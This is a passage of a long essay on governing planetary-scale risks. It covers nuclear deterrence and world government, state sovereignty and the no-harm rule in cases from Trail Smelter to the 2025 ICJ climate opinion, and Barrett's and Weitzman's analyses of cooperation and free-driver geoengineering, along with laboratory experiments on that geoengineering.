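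The two sides cannot settle this by pointing to the years without a nuclear war. If the risk had been one per cent a year since 1945, the chance of avoiding war for 81 years would be 0.99⁸¹, or about 44 per cent, so the record would hardly be surprising. Over another century, the same yearly risk would give about a 63 per cent chance of war, while a yearly risk of a tenth of a per cent would give less than 10 per cent. The record makes a yearly risk of five per cent very unlikely, but it gives little evidence about which of the lower figures is right. Deudney concedes that the likelihood of nuclear use is essentially unanswerable.

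Even a high risk of accidents would not by itself justify common government, because states could reduce the risk by agreeing to have fewer weapons and make them slower to launch. Deudney himself proposes to "lengthen the fuse" by having states dismantle deployed weapons and keep only the guarded means of rebuilding them. But he also thinks that states have failed to maintain their agreements, and later events have supported him. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026.

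Deterrence also works only on an identifiable opponent with something to lose. A terrorist group with a stolen weapon may have no territory to threaten, and a laboratory may release a dangerous organism by accident. A country cannot credibly threaten to bomb another over emissions from its power stations. Waltz's objection is therefore serious when applied to missiles held by governments, but it has little bearing on carbon dioxide, pathogens or mirror bacteria.

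### Reach and control

Technology has changed the area over which people can harm one another, and political units have sometimes changed with it. Engelsberg Ideas' *How war created the nation state and yet could destroy it* gives the example of gunpowder, which overwhelmed the princely states of the sixteenth century. But The Wilson Quarterly's *The Nation-State* points out that states survived the railway and the long-range bomber, which also threatened national sovereignty.

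A prince with cannon could break down a rival's walls, march in and govern the place, so the weapon that created the danger also helped to create a larger government. A missile can destroy a city on another continent, but it doesn't put anyone there to govern it. The area that weapons can threaten has grown much faster than the area that anyone can control. Deudney makes the related point that nuclear weapons have made it easier for states to destroy one another and harder for them to conquer one another.

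Newer weapons have longer reach but do not always bring intense violence interdependence. In 2025 Ukrainian drones hit Russian bombers as far away as Siberia, using AI trained to recognise the aircraft from photographs of one in a museum, according to The New Atlantis' *A Shakeup Is Coming for the Nation-State*. The article predicts that such weapons will unsettle the nation-state but acknowledges that the raid did not change the slow fighting at the front. Russia and Ukraine were still fighting over land. Gavin (2026), in *The Meaning of Place*, observes more generally that competition has moved into space, cyberspace and nuclear security while traditional geography continues to shape conflict.

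The claim that the area of danger is now the whole earth is true of the possible victims, because no country is out of range, but less true of the possible attackers. Nine states have nuclear weapons and fewer can deliver them to any continent, so strict control of those nine arsenals would remove most of the present danger without governing the other 184 members of the United Nations. That would not be enough for long if other states built weapons, and Deudney notes that a growing number could do so with reasonable effort. Any lasting system would have to inspect those countries too.

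### Why the need has not produced the government

Even if the earth needs a common government, it may not get one. Deudney says that states have usually formed when one group became strong enough to subdue the rest or when several groups joined against an outside enemy. Nuclear weapons make it necessary to escape anarchy, but they also block conquest, and the earth as a whole has no outside enemy. Climate change and similar dangers threaten everybody, but they are mostly side effects of what everybody does, and such dangers have been much less effective at uniting people than a hostile army.

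Hans Morgenthau, a leading theorist of power politics, had reached a similar impasse. He thought a world state was necessary but impossible until people felt the sort of loyalty to the world that they feel to a nation. Inoguchi (2008), reviewing Deudney's main book, *Bounding Power*, objects that the route to world government is unclear, including who would persuade the nuclear states to give up their weapons and how this could happen without the violence and rigid hierarchy that Deudney's theory aims to avoid. Deudney once expected that the use of a nuclear weapon would shock states into reform, but he now thinks it might lead to more arms racing and nuclear use.

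A widely felt need can still influence policy. Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, believed that nuclear weapons had given humanity a common interest more important than the struggle between classes. Ronald Reagan also strongly disliked the weapons. Deudney credits such ideas with shaping the treaties that ended the Cold War, although historians cite many other causes for its end, including the Soviet Union's economic troubles. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000. States made most of these cuts without an authority above them, which supports the reform school. But 12,000 warheads are still enough to cause the catastrophe that the revolution school fears.

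### More states since 1955

The number of countries has grown since 1955, although political units might have been expected to become larger if weapons had outgrown every country, as von Neumann thought. The United Nations had 76 members at the end of 1955 and reached 193 when South Sudan joined in 2011. These figures slightly exaggerate the change because some of the new members, such as Japan and Switzerland, were old countries that had not yet joined. Most, however, were new countries formed when larger units broke up, above all the European colonial empires. The Soviet Union, which had more than 25,000 nuclear weapons, split into fifteen countries in 1991.

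This is strong evidence against any simple rule that technologies with longer reach lead to larger states. It may even follow from von Neumann's own premise. People have reason to accept the drawbacks of a large country while its size keeps them safer, but if no country can be large enough to withstand a nuclear attack, a big country is not much safer than a small one in that respect. People who want their own government then give up less protection by leaving. Peace and open trade have helped too, since a small country can sell abroad what it could not sell at home.

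States have also moved part of their defence into larger groups. NATO, the US-led alliance, had 15 members at the end of 1955 and now has 32, most of which rely on American nuclear weapons. Elkins, in *The Second Magellanic Age*, expects nation-states to go on multiplying while they share more of their functions with organisations that have no territory. If he is right, the number of states is a poor measure of how far government has adapted.

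Herz changed his mind while colonies were still becoming states. When *Polity* published *The Territorial State Revisited* (Herz, 1968), it introduced him as retracting some of his earlier ideas. Stirk reports that Herz called his 1957 essay somewhat rash and saw signs of a "new territoriality", in which states might again be meaningful units. One sign was the intercontinental missile. In the 1950s each superpower had kept bases on its allies' land, which suggested that the allies' borders no longer meant much. Intercontinental missiles could cross any border, but they also reduced the need for foreign bases because a country could launch them from home.

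Herz feared that it was almost too late for the new territoriality, and he described many of the new states as synthetic and unviable. But he now saw the alternative as "genuine, raw chaos", and he did not expect government above the state to replace failing states. His revision therefore weakened the case for world government, because territorial states might last longer than he had thought and their collapse might leave nothing better in their place.

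### Where the argument still holds

A weaker conclusion survives these objections. If a state can neither keep a danger out nor deter those who cause it, its safety depends on what happens at the source, so it has good reason to want some say over the activity that causes the danger. The Maldives is in this position with carbon dioxide emissions, and every state would be if a laboratory were close to making mirror bacteria. This does not require a world government with general powers, because the shared authority need only cover the dangerous activity.

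How strong shared control must be depends on how much cheating the danger allows. The ozone layer could bear a few years of illegal CFC-11 production, so a treaty with slow and imperfect enforcement was enough. Nuclear weapons leave less room for failure, though a few hidden warheads would be less dangerous than thousands on alert. With a self-replicating organism that nobody can recall, a single violation might be too many. Control would then have to come close to what a government has at home, with inspectors who can enter laboratories and an authority that can close them.

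## Sovereignty and harm that crosses borders

Few governments would let foreign inspectors close their laboratories. But sovereignty also gives states legal claims against one another when harm crosses a border.

Sovereignty lets a state do as it likes at home and also demand that nobody harm it from abroad. These claims can conflict when, for example, smoke from a factory kills crops across the border. Both governments can then invoke sovereignty, one to defend the factory and the other to protect its fields. Such disputes used to arise mostly between neighbours, but technologies with planetary effects can cause them between any two countries.

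### Krasner's four meanings

People use the word "sovereignty" for several things, and planetary effects do not weaken all of them. The American political scientist Stephen Krasner distinguishes four:

- **International legal sovereignty** is recognition by other states as an independent equal, which lets a government sign treaties and send ambassadors.
- **Westphalian sovereignty**, which takes its name from the peace treaties of 1648, is freedom from outside authority within one's own territory.
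- **Domestic sovereignty** is an organised government's effective control of what happens inside its borders.
- **Interdependence sovereignty** is the ability to regulate what crosses the border, such as goods, people, money, information and pollutants.

A state can have one of these without another. Taiwan governs itself effectively, but few states recognise it. Krasner points out in the Belfer Center's *Recognition* that many recognised states do not govern effectively at home, and that failed states are the extreme case.

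Planetary effects mainly weaken interdependence sovereignty, a state's ability to control what crosses its borders. Tuvalu, a group of low Pacific islands, has a seat at the United Nations, a working government and no foreign rulers, yet it cannot keep out carbon dioxide emitted elsewhere. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, held in its 2025 advisory opinion *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* that a state does not necessarily cease to exist when it loses one of the elements of statehood. Tuvalu might therefore remain a state even if the sea covered it.

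A treaty with inspectors limits Westphalian sovereignty more than a gas drifting across the border does, because the treaty lets outsiders exercise some authority inside the country. Governments that sign such a treaty give up some freedom from outside authority to regain some control over what enters their territory. Krasner's work suggests that this would not be much of a break with the past. He calls the sovereign state model "organized hypocrisy" because rulers have long professed its principles and broken them when it suited them.

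Domestic sovereignty matters most in the country where the harm originates. The law on cross-border harm relies on governments to stop harm from leaving their territory, and a government that does not control its territory cannot do this.

### An island and a smelter

The no-harm rule is a state's legal duty to take due care that activities under its control do not cause significant damage beyond its borders. The rule began with a dispute over Palmas, a small island between the Philippines and the Dutch East Indies. In 1906 an American general visited the island and learned that the Dutch considered it theirs. The United States argued that Spain had discovered Palmas and ceded it in 1898 along with the Philippines. In 1928 the Swiss arbitrator Max Huber awarded it to the Netherlands, because the Dutch had acted as its government peacefully for a long time, while Spain had at most discovered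 it.

Huber described territorial sovereignty as the exclusive right to act as a state within an area. This right, he said, brings a duty to protect the rights of other states there, including their right to be left intact in peace and war. A state that did not govern a place could not perform this duty, which was one reason discovery alone was not enough to establish sovereignty.

The rule was first applied to pollution in a dispute between Canada and the United States. A company smelted lead and zinc at Trail in British Columbia, about seven miles from the border, and sulphur dioxide drifted down the Columbia valley into Washington State. In 1935 the two governments agreed that Canada would pay $350,000 for damage before 1932 and that three arbitrators, an American, a Canadian and a Belgian, would settle the rest. The United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (1941) contains their two awards.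 In the first, in 1938, they granted $78,000 for damage up to October 1937 but refused to compensate businesses whose customers had become poorer, because they thought such losses too indirect.

In 1941 the Trail Smelter arbitrators stated a general rule that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another, if the case is "of serious consequence" and the proof is "clear and convincing". They also put the smelter under lasting controls. Scientists had tracked the smelter's fumes for three years with balloons, aircraft and automatic recorders. The arbitrators found no new damage between October 1937 and October 1940.

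The rule worked well in this case, but the conditions were unusually favorable. The pollution came from one chimney in one valley, and both governments wanted a settlement. The arbitrators remarked that an American company might one day injure Canadian interests, so each side had reason to accept a rule it might later need. The Maldives and the United States do not share that interest over carbon dioxide, because the Maldives emits too little to do the United States comparable harm.

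The arbitrators also found no earlier international decision on air pollution, so they drew on decisions of the United States Supreme Court, including one in Georgia's suit over fumes from copper smelters in Tennessee. International law adopted the rule without a court like the Supreme Court, which has authority over every American state. The Trail arbitrators had only the authority that Canada and the United States had agreed to give them.

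### Stockholm and the articles of 2001

In June 1972 governments met in Stockholm for the first global conference on the environment. Under Principle 21 of their declaration, states have the sovereign right to exploit their own resources under their own environmental policies, and the responsibility to ensure that activities under their control do not damage other states or areas beyond any state's jurisdiction, such as the high seas. This responsibility is broader than the one in the Trail award, which covered only fumes that harmed another state.

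The declaration was not binding. Handl (2012), in *Declaration of the United Nations Conference on the Human Environment (Stockholm Declaration)*, notes that some countries questioned at the time whether the duty was part of customary law, the law that grows out of what states consistently do and accept as binding, but he finds no doubt about it today. Governments found it harder to agree on warnings. Delegates deleted a draft principle on giving other states prior information after an objection from Brazil, which was then planning a huge dam upstream of Argentina.

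Principle 21 does not specify how much care a state must take or how much damage is too much. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, addressed both questions in *Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), a set of articles with commentary. It defines "significant" harm as more than detectable but not necessarily serious or substantial. The harm must have a real, objectively measurable effect on something like health, farming, industry or the environment in the other state.

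A risk can also trigger the duty before any harm occurs. The Commission combines the probability of an accident with the size of the harm, so the articles cover a high chance of significant harm and a low chance of disaster, but not a very low chance of harm that would be merely significant. Under this definition, the rule would cover a laboratory close to making mirror bacteria even if its scientists thought an escape very unlikely.

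The standard of care is due diligence, which means a state must do what it reasonably can but need not guarantee success. Under the articles, a state should take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm or at least to minimise the risk. A government that makes good laws, enforces them and watches for new dangers does not break the rule merely because an accident happens. It is generally not responsible for consequences that nobody could have foreseen.

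A government cannot, however, excuse itself by pointing to its own lax laws. The Commission's commentary cites the *Alabama* arbitration, which concerned warships that British yards built for the Confederacy during the American Civil War. Britain argued that due diligence meant the care governments ordinarily take in their own affairs. The arbitrators objected that this overlooked a neutral state's duty to strengthen laws that were too weak. After the Sandoz fire of 1986, the Swiss government acknowledged that it had failed to exercise due diligence by not regulating its pharmaceutical industry adequately.

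The articles give a state at risk a right to be consulted but no veto. They also cover only harm that follows physically from an activity, without a further policy decision in between. They therefore cover the risk that a weapons stockpile blows up by accident, but not the risk that a government uses it. The no-harm rule does little to address deliberate use, the danger that most worried von Neumann and Herz.

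The General Assembly took note of the articles on preventing transboundary harm (Pemmaraju, 2023, *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*), but states had not turned them into a treaty by 2015 (International Law Commission, 2015, *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*). Their force comes mainly from the customary law they describe.

### The opinion of July 2025

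For decades governments could argue that the duty to prevent significant harm to other countries covered only direct harm from one country to another. Climate change doesn't fit that description, because all countries contribute to it and no single source of emissions causes any particular flood. When the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what duties states have to one another over greenhouse gases, some governments argued that this duty did not apply. The judges unanimously concluded that it covers the climate. Emissions that do little by themselves can still count, because the danger comes from total emissions.

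The judges called the standard of due diligence "stringent" in this field because the science is well established and the risk is urgent. They said that a state must regulate private companies as well as its own agencies. Each state must act according to its means, so a rich country has to do more than a poor one, but poverty is not a general exemption. A state outside the climate treaties still owes the customary duty and has to show that its policies meet it. The United States has been outside the Paris Agreement since January 2026.

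The judges found that a state acts unlawfully when it fails to take the care that the law requires, for example by granting licences to explore for fossil fuels or by neglecting to limit companies' emissions. Burning coal is not in itself unlawful. The judges also found that a state that fails in its duty is responsible whether or not anyone can show that a particular loss resulted. A victim needs to prove cause only when seeking reparation.

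An advisory opinion is not binding, but the customary duty the judges described is. Governments whose legal arguments the judges rejected may keep emitting.

### A drought after spraying begins

Suppose a rich northern state starts spreading sulphate particles in the stratosphere to cool the earth. Two years later, the rains fail in a country of the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. The spraying is a plausible cause, because climate models suggest that particles concentrated in the northern hemisphere would shift tropical rain southwards, and three of the Sahel's four driest summers between 1900 and 2010 came after large northern volcanic eruptions. Treaties on weather and climate intervention might also apply, but the no-harm rule does not depend on them.

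The Sahelian state would have to show that the northern state had failed to exercise due diligence. The 2025 opinion is about greenhouse gases, not particles, but the duty is general, and the judges said states should use technologies that create further risks with "prudence and caution". A government that sprayed without studying the effect on African rain, or without consulting the countries there, would probably lose on this point. In 2015 the court found that Costa Rica had broken the law by building a road along a river on its border with Nicaragua without first assessing the environmental impact, even though Nicaragua could not prove that the road had done significant harm.

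A careful government would be much harder to sue. If it had published its studies, consulted widely and adjusted its flights as evidence came in, it could argue that it had done everything due diligence requires and that it was protecting other countries from warming. In that case, there might be no one legally at fault for the drought.

A failed harvest easily counts as significant harm, so the next difficulty is proving what caused it. The court requires a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the damage. In a claim over carbon dioxide, scientists can often show that warming made a heatwave worse, but the claimant must then isolate one emitter's contribution. In the drought case there is only one sprayer, but it is hard to show that its particles stopped the rain.

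The evidence would be statistical, from climate models run many times with and without the particles. Let *p*₀ be the yearly chance of a drought that severe without spraying and *p*₁ the chance with it. The share of such droughts caused by the spraying is then roughly 1 − *p*₀/*p*₁. If spraying raised the chance from 10 to 25 per cent, the share would be 60 per cent. The spraying would then probably have caused the drought, but there would be a 40 per cent chance that it would have happened anyway. That is well short of the "clear and convincing" proof that the Trail arbitrators required, and no judgment establishes whether the court would find it certain enough.

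More droughts would strengthen the country's case. If it suffered five in ten years, the probability of that many without spraying would be about one in 600, assuming that each year is independent of the last. Dry years in the Sahel tend to cluster, as they did in the 1970s and 1980s, so the true probability would be higher and the evidence weaker. The country would also have this evidence only after suffering the five droughts.

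### Finding a court and a remedy

The Sahelian state could not simply take the northern state to court, because the court in The Hague can judge a dispute only if both sides have consented. They can consent to a single case, as Canada and the United States did over Trail, or in advance through a treaty or a general declaration. A little over seventy states have made such a declaration, many of them with exceptions, and Britain is the only permanent member of the UN Security Council among them. The UN climate convention's article on disputes leaves states free to decide whether to accept the court. The law of the sea treaty has compulsory procedures for its members, but they protect the marine environment, so a drought on land is a poor fit.

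A powerful state that does not want to be judged can defy an international court, as France did in the 1970s. Australia and New Zealand sued France at the International Court of Justice over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific, which spread fallout far beyond French territory. France denied that the court had jurisdiction and did not appear. In June 1973 the court ordered it to avoid tests that deposited fallout on the two countries, but France carried out more that summer and the next. It then announced that it would move its tests underground, and the judges dropped the case because they found it no longer had a purpose. By then, France had also withdrawn its general consent to the court's jurisdiction.

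Public and diplomatic pressure, including the lawsuit, may have helped end the tests. But a government that thought cooling the planet was vital to its security might well resist such pressure as stubbornly as the testing government did.

If the court heard the Sahelian state's case and found a breach, it could order the northern state to stop and to promise not to start again, without proof that the particles had caused the drought. Countries that had suffered no harm might also be able to ask for an order to stop, because the International Court of Justice regards the duty to protect the climate from greenhouse gases as owed to all states. That reasoning could easily be extended to particles. These countries could not claim compensation for themselves, and they would still need the northern state's consent to the court's jurisdiction.

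An order to stop could itself do harm. If the spraying had gone on for decades and was offsetting a good deal of warming, ending it abruptly would bring that warming back worldwide within a few years. The judges might have to order a gradual reduction, and countries that were not parties to the case would have a strong interest in its pace.

Reparation is meant to restore the situation that would have existed without the wrong. No state can restore a season's lost rain, so the remedy would mostly be money. The International Court of Justice may, in exceptional cases, award a lump sum when the size of the loss is uncertain. In 2022 it used lump sums in ordering Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million for war damage, after Congo had asked for more than $11 billion. In the court's first award for environmental damage, in 2018, Costa Rica received about $380,000 of the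 roughly $6.7 million it had requested. If the loser refuses to pay, the winner can turn to the Security Council, where a permanent member can veto any measure against itself.

### How well the rule fits planetary effects

The argument for the rule is that it makes the government with authority over the source of a planetary effect responsible for the harm abroad. The duty binds even states that never signed an environmental treaty, and it has expanded with the problem, from fumes in one valley to the whole atmosphere. The rule works without a world government, as each state keeps control of its own factories and laboratories but must consider people elsewhere when using that control.

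National courts can sometimes compel governments to act where international courts cannot. In 2019 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands upheld an order that the Dutch government cut the country's emissions by at least a quarter from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The judges relied mainly on human rights, but they also drew on the no-harm principle when they rejected the argument that Dutch emissions were only a small part of the world's. This works only where judges are willing to rule on such matters and the government obeys them.

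The rule requires studies, warnings and precautions while harm is still only a risk. Critics say it acts after the event, which is true of most lawsuits, since a claimant usually has little to show a court before the damage appears. Judges can issue urgent orders in the meantime, though France ignored one. A late judgment still has value when people can stop and repair the harm, as with the Trail fumes. If a mirror bacterium were spreading through the world's soils, no court order could reverse the spread, and no state could pay for the damage.

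The need for states to consent to a court's judgment is the more serious weakness, because it lets the states most able to cause planetary effects avoid judgment. This requirement comes from sovereignty, which is also the basis of the victim state's claim. Governments obey much of international law without a court to make them because they want others to obey it too, but that motive is weaker for a state that causes far more harm than it receives.

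The rule also works poorly when many states each contribute a small share of the harm, although the 2025 opinion partly answers this objection. The judges said that scientists can work out each state's share of emissions, and that a victim may sue one responsible state without suing all the others. Suppose that warming does $1 billion of damage to an island, that one state produced 2 per cent of the emissions, and that a quarter of its emissions were more than due diligence allowed. If judges divided the loss in proportion, that state would owe $5 million. The island would need dozens of such cases to recover much of its loss, each with its own argument about consent and about how much the defendant should have cut. No state would owe anything for the loss caused by lawful emissions.

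Lawsuits against single states therefore cannot replace a joint limit on emissions. The judges recognised this and paired the no-harm rule with a duty to cooperate, because states' separate efforts may achieve little. That duty requires states to try in good faith to agree on collective action, but not to conclude a treaty.

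## When one state can act alone and when all must cooperate

A limit on emissions is hard to agree on because most of the large economies must take part. One government can address some other planetary problems alone. In 2022 NASA, the American space agency, crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a harmless asteroid about 160 metres across, and shortened its orbit around a larger asteroid by about half an hour. If an asteroid were heading for the earth, the United States could try the same thing without a treaty, and everyone would benefit if it worked.

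In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett classified global public goods, which are benefits that reach every country if they reach any, and that one country can enjoy without leaving less for the rest. Anomaly (2009), in a review titled *Why Cooperate*, places Barrett's classes on a spectrum, from goods that a single country can supply to goods that require every country's cooperation.

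### Adding efforts together, or relying on the best one

Cutting emissions is an aggregate effort, because the result depends on the total that all countries cut. Suppose that a tonne of carbon dioxide does $100 of damage worldwide and costs $40 to avoid. A country that suffers a twentieth of the damage would spend $40 to save itself $5, so it leaves the cutting to others. If twenty such countries each cut a tonne, each would spend $40 and save $100. Enjoying the benefit while leaving the cost to others is called free riding, and when most countries do it, emissions are cut too little.

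An aggregate effort does not need every country. Anomaly points out that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to matter. But the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997, set limits for only 38 wealthy countries, which left more than 150 others able to free-ride. Barrett contrasts it with the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which used trade sanctions against countries that stayed out. Anomaly thinks the difference in design also needs explaining, and one likely reason is that industry had cheap substitutes for the gases that harm the ozone layer but nothing comparable for coal and oil.

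Deflecting an asteroid is a single best effort, because one successful mission is enough. Governments may still do too little, since each would rather another capable country paid. For a few weeks in early 2025, astronomers estimated that an asteroid about 60 metres across had up to a 3 per cent chance of hitting the earth in 2032. The possible impact points lay along a line from the eastern Pacific across northern South America and Africa to South Asia. The United States, which had the most experience of deflection, was not on the line. Later observations ruled out an impact. If a mission had been needed, pushing the asteroid too gently might have moved the impact from one country to another, so the countries along the line would have wanted a say in the mission.

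### Smallpox and the weakest link

Eradicating a disease depends on the country that does least. In 1967, when the WHO stepped up its campaign against smallpox, the disease was still established in about thirty countries and killed roughly two million people a year. The virus could spread from any of them to countries that had eliminated it. In 1972 a pilgrim brought it home to Yugoslavia, which had not had a case for four decades. The outbreak infected 175 people and killed 35, and the government vaccinated most of the population within weeks.

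Free riding is less tempting when every country must do its part, as in the eradication of smallpox. Extra emissions cuts in one country can make up for inaction in another, but no amount of extra vaccination in France could make up for a gap in Ethiopia. A country therefore has good reason to finish its own part if it expects all the others to succeed, and less reason to start if it expects them to fail. Rich countries stood to gain a great deal because they could stop vaccinating once the virus was gone. The United States alone had been spending more than $100 million a year on vaccination, while the campaign cost about $300 million in total, roughly a third of it from abroad. The Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, and an American, Donald Henderson, directed the work. The last natural case was a hospital cook in Somalia in 1977.

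Smallpox was also easier to eradicate because it gave its victims an unmistakable rash, so health workers could find each case and vaccinate the people around it. By contrast, most people infected with polio have no symptoms. The campaign against polio began in 1988, and the wild virus was still circulating in Afghanistan and Pakistan in 2025. Money and goodwill are not enough when vaccinators cannot safely reach children. Because one collapsed state can prevent eradication everywhere, Barrett suggests that a stable community of states may itself be a global public good.

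Smallpox has been eradicated, and the remaining official stocks of the virus are in two laboratories, in Atlanta and in Koltsovo in Siberia. In 2018 Canadian scientists reported that they had rebuilt horsepox, a related virus, from pieces of DNA ordered by post. Some critics said they should not have published the method, because others might use it to rebuild smallpox. Keeping the disease extinct now depends on many people choosing not to rebuild the virus.

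### Mutual restraint

Barrett's chapter on mutual restraint concerns "agreeing what states ought not to do". The number of states that must hold back depends on how much harm one can do alone. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. France and China did not join and kept testing, but fallout still dropped sharply, because each test added only its own fallout. One release of smallpox could undo the eradication campaign, so restraint with smallpox has to be nearly complete.

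States sometimes have reason to show restraint even when no one enforces it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) models two rival states that could each develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It sets the risk of catastrophe at 15 per cent, based on surveys of researchers. A state does better to pause when the possible harm from losing control outweighs its expected gain from racing, and the better choice also depends on how far ahead one side is. In one of the model's four cases, both states prefer to pause and neither would gain by cheating.

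Governments easily agree on common standards, such as a shared system of time, which Barrett discussed in the Carnegie Council talk *Why Cooperate* (2007). A country that kept its own system of time would mostly inconvenience itself. States coordinate fairly easily but struggle to cooperate voluntarily or to enforce agreements, according to *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021), lecture slides on a later paper by Barrett. Restraint is hardest when at least one government would gain by going ahead regardless of what the others do.

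### The free driver

In *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, the economist Martin Weitzman (2015) studied how one state can act alone, using the example of solar geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the earth by reflecting sunlight. He cites an estimate that putting enough particles in the stratosphere to offset the warming expected this century would cost about eight billion dollars a year. That is so much cheaper than cutting emissions that a determined country with a medium-sized economy could do it alone. Weitzman called such a country a free driver. Acting is so cheap for it that it sets the outcome for everyone, and it may do too much.

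Suppose that five countries want the earth cooled by 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 degrees, and that acting costs almost nothing. Each country's loss is the square of the difference between the cooling it gets and the cooling it wants. Countries can add cooling but not remove it. If the others stopped at 1.5 degrees, the country that wants 2 would add another half a degree, and no country would then want to add more, so the result is 2 degrees whatever the other four do.

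| Cooling (degrees) | Country wanting 0 | Country wanting 0.5 | Country wanting 1 | Country wanting 1.5 | Country wanting 2 | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 2.25 | 4 | 7.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 2.25 | 3.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 3.75 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 7.5 |

The free driver's choice produces a total loss of 7.5, three times the loss at 1 degree. A complete ban on cooling would also produce a loss of 7.5, but the largest share would fall on the country that wants 2 degrees. The two totals are equal because of the numbers in this example. If four countries wanted no cooling and one wanted 2 degrees, free driving would produce a loss of 16 and a ban only 4. The case for a ban therefore depends on how many countries want some cooling, which is an empirical matter that the theory does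 not settle.

A free rider does too little because action is expensive and most of the benefit goes to others, while a free driver does too much because action is cheap and others bear most of the harm. Climate change could involve both, if years of free riding on emissions cuts left some countries desperate enough to start cooling the planet. The review *Strategic dimensions of solar geoengineering* (Heyen and Tavoni, 2024) describes a simulation with thirteen world regions in which, without cooperation, the regions that suffer most from warming cool the planet too much at the expense of the rest.

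### Weitzman's voting rule

Weitzman proposed that countries vote on the amount of cooling. In his model, a country's loss is proportional to the gap between the actual cooling and the amount it prefers, with a weight of λ for each degree too much and a smaller weight of 1 − λ for each degree too little. An increase then needs the approval of at least a share λ of the voters, while a decrease needs only a share 1 − λ. He suggested setting λ at three quarters, which makes a degree too much three times as bad as a degree too little and lets three quarters of the voters raise the level or one quarter lower it.

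Weitzman proved that the level of cooling that survives every such vote also has the smallest total loss. Let *F* be the share of people who already have as much cooling as they want, or more. A small increase harms them by λ*F* and benefits everybody else by (1 − λ)(1 − *F*). The benefit is larger exactly when 1 − *F*, the share of people who would vote for the increase, is greater than λ.

If the five countries have equal populations, a move from zero to half a degree passes with four votes out of five. Any further increase gets only three votes and fails. Going back to zero needs two votes and gets one, so the level stays at 0.5. Simple majority rule, which treats both mistakes as equally bad, would set the level at 1 degree.

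The vote has two advantages over a treaty on emissions. Countries do not have to divide up a large bill or pay one another, and no country gains by exaggerating, because it votes only on whether it wants more or less. Weitzman would give countries votes in proportion to population, so India and China together could block any increase or force a decrease.

It would be hard to persuade the free driver to take part. The country that wants 2 degrees of cooling can get it alone for almost nothing, but would get only half a degree under the plan. Weitzman called the plan naive, since states have rarely let an international vote bind them. He thought they might agree on the threshold early, before any of them knew which side of it they would be on. The theorem also depends on his assumption that every country has the same λ. A country that thought too little cooling was far worse than too much would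 have no reason to accept the calculation or its result.

### If others can undo the cooling

Weitzman assumed that countries could not easily reverse each other's cooling. In theory they could, by releasing gases or particles that warm the air or by removing the reflective particles. Heyen and Tavoni describe a simple model in which this ability stops the free driver. One country would cool the planet if its rival could not reverse the cooling, but it knows the rival would cancel the effect, so it doesn't spend the money.

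That favorable result does not hold in a richer model, in which countries choose how much to cool or warm and can also sign treaties. If they want similar temperatures, nobody uses the countermeasure and it makes no difference. If they want very different temperatures, each side spends more and more to cancel the other's work. Countries can agree to a moratorium to avoid this escalation, but a moratorium is sometimes worse for the world than letting the free driver set the temperature.

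Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues (2020), in *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty*, tested both ideas on 144 students at the University of Bologna. The researchers called the activity "production" and never mentioned the climate. The students worked in teams of two, each representing a country, and teammates had to agree on every choice. The teams played ten rounds in pairs, then fifteen in groups of six. In each round a team received 150 tokens, worth half a euro cent each, and could buy up to 15 units of production at 4 tokens a unit. The units bought by all the teams in a group were added together. In each group of six, two teams had an ideal total of 2, two of 6 and two of 10, and every team lost 10 tokens for each unit the total was above or below its ideal.

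The group as a whole would have earned the most with a total of 6. But a team with an ideal of 10 gained 10 tokens for every 4 it spent until the total reached 10, so self-interested teams would be expected to push the total to 10. The average total was 9.8, and the two teams that wanted the most bought 86 per cent of it. The group earned 82 per cent of the most it could have earned. It would have earned 75 per cent if no team had bought anything, so free driving was wasteful but still slightly better than a ban would have been in this game.

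Half the students could also buy negative units, down to minus 15, to cancel what others had produced. Their average total was 5.97, almost exactly the best total of 6, but they earned only 34 per cent of the maximum, less than half of what they would have kept by doing nothing. Totals varied widely between rounds. They were exactly 6 in about one round in twenty-three, at or below zero in 23 per cent, and 15 or more in 16 per cent. Of the 66 percentage points lost, 22 came from tokens spent on producing and cancelling, and 44 from missing the best total. Even the teams that wanted the least production, and so had the most reason to welcome cancelling, earned 33 tokens a round instead of 70.

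Teams mostly failed because each had to guess what five others would do. When only two teams played, they lost just 8 per cent of the maximum by missing the best total. The swings shrank with practice, though they never disappeared. Real governments could talk to one another, which the teams could not, and would see a rival's aircraft before the temperature changed. The result is therefore better evidence of the danger of secrecy and haste than of how often governments would fight over the temperature.

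### Paying the free driver, and other experiments

The countries that suffer from too much cooling could pay the free driver to stop. In the example with five countries, cooling by 1 degree instead of 2 reduces the losses of the three that want the least cooling by 6 in total and increases the free driver's loss by 1, so the three could compensate the free driver and still be better off. They would also have to pay the country that wants 1.5 degrees, which could otherwise add half a degree itself, but 0.25 would be enough.

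Ghidoni, Abatayo and colleagues (2023), in *Governing Climate Geoengineering*, tested conditional payments in the Bologna game. They used the earlier results for comparison, which brought the number of students to 264. A team could promise tokens to another team if it produced no more than a stated amount, and the software enforced the promise. When teams could offer whatever they liked, the average total in groups of six fell only from 9.8 to 9.5, which could easily be chance. When the experimenters allowed only a few standard offers and let the two highest teams receive a payment only if both cut back, the average fell to 8.2 and the group's earnings rose by eight percentage points.

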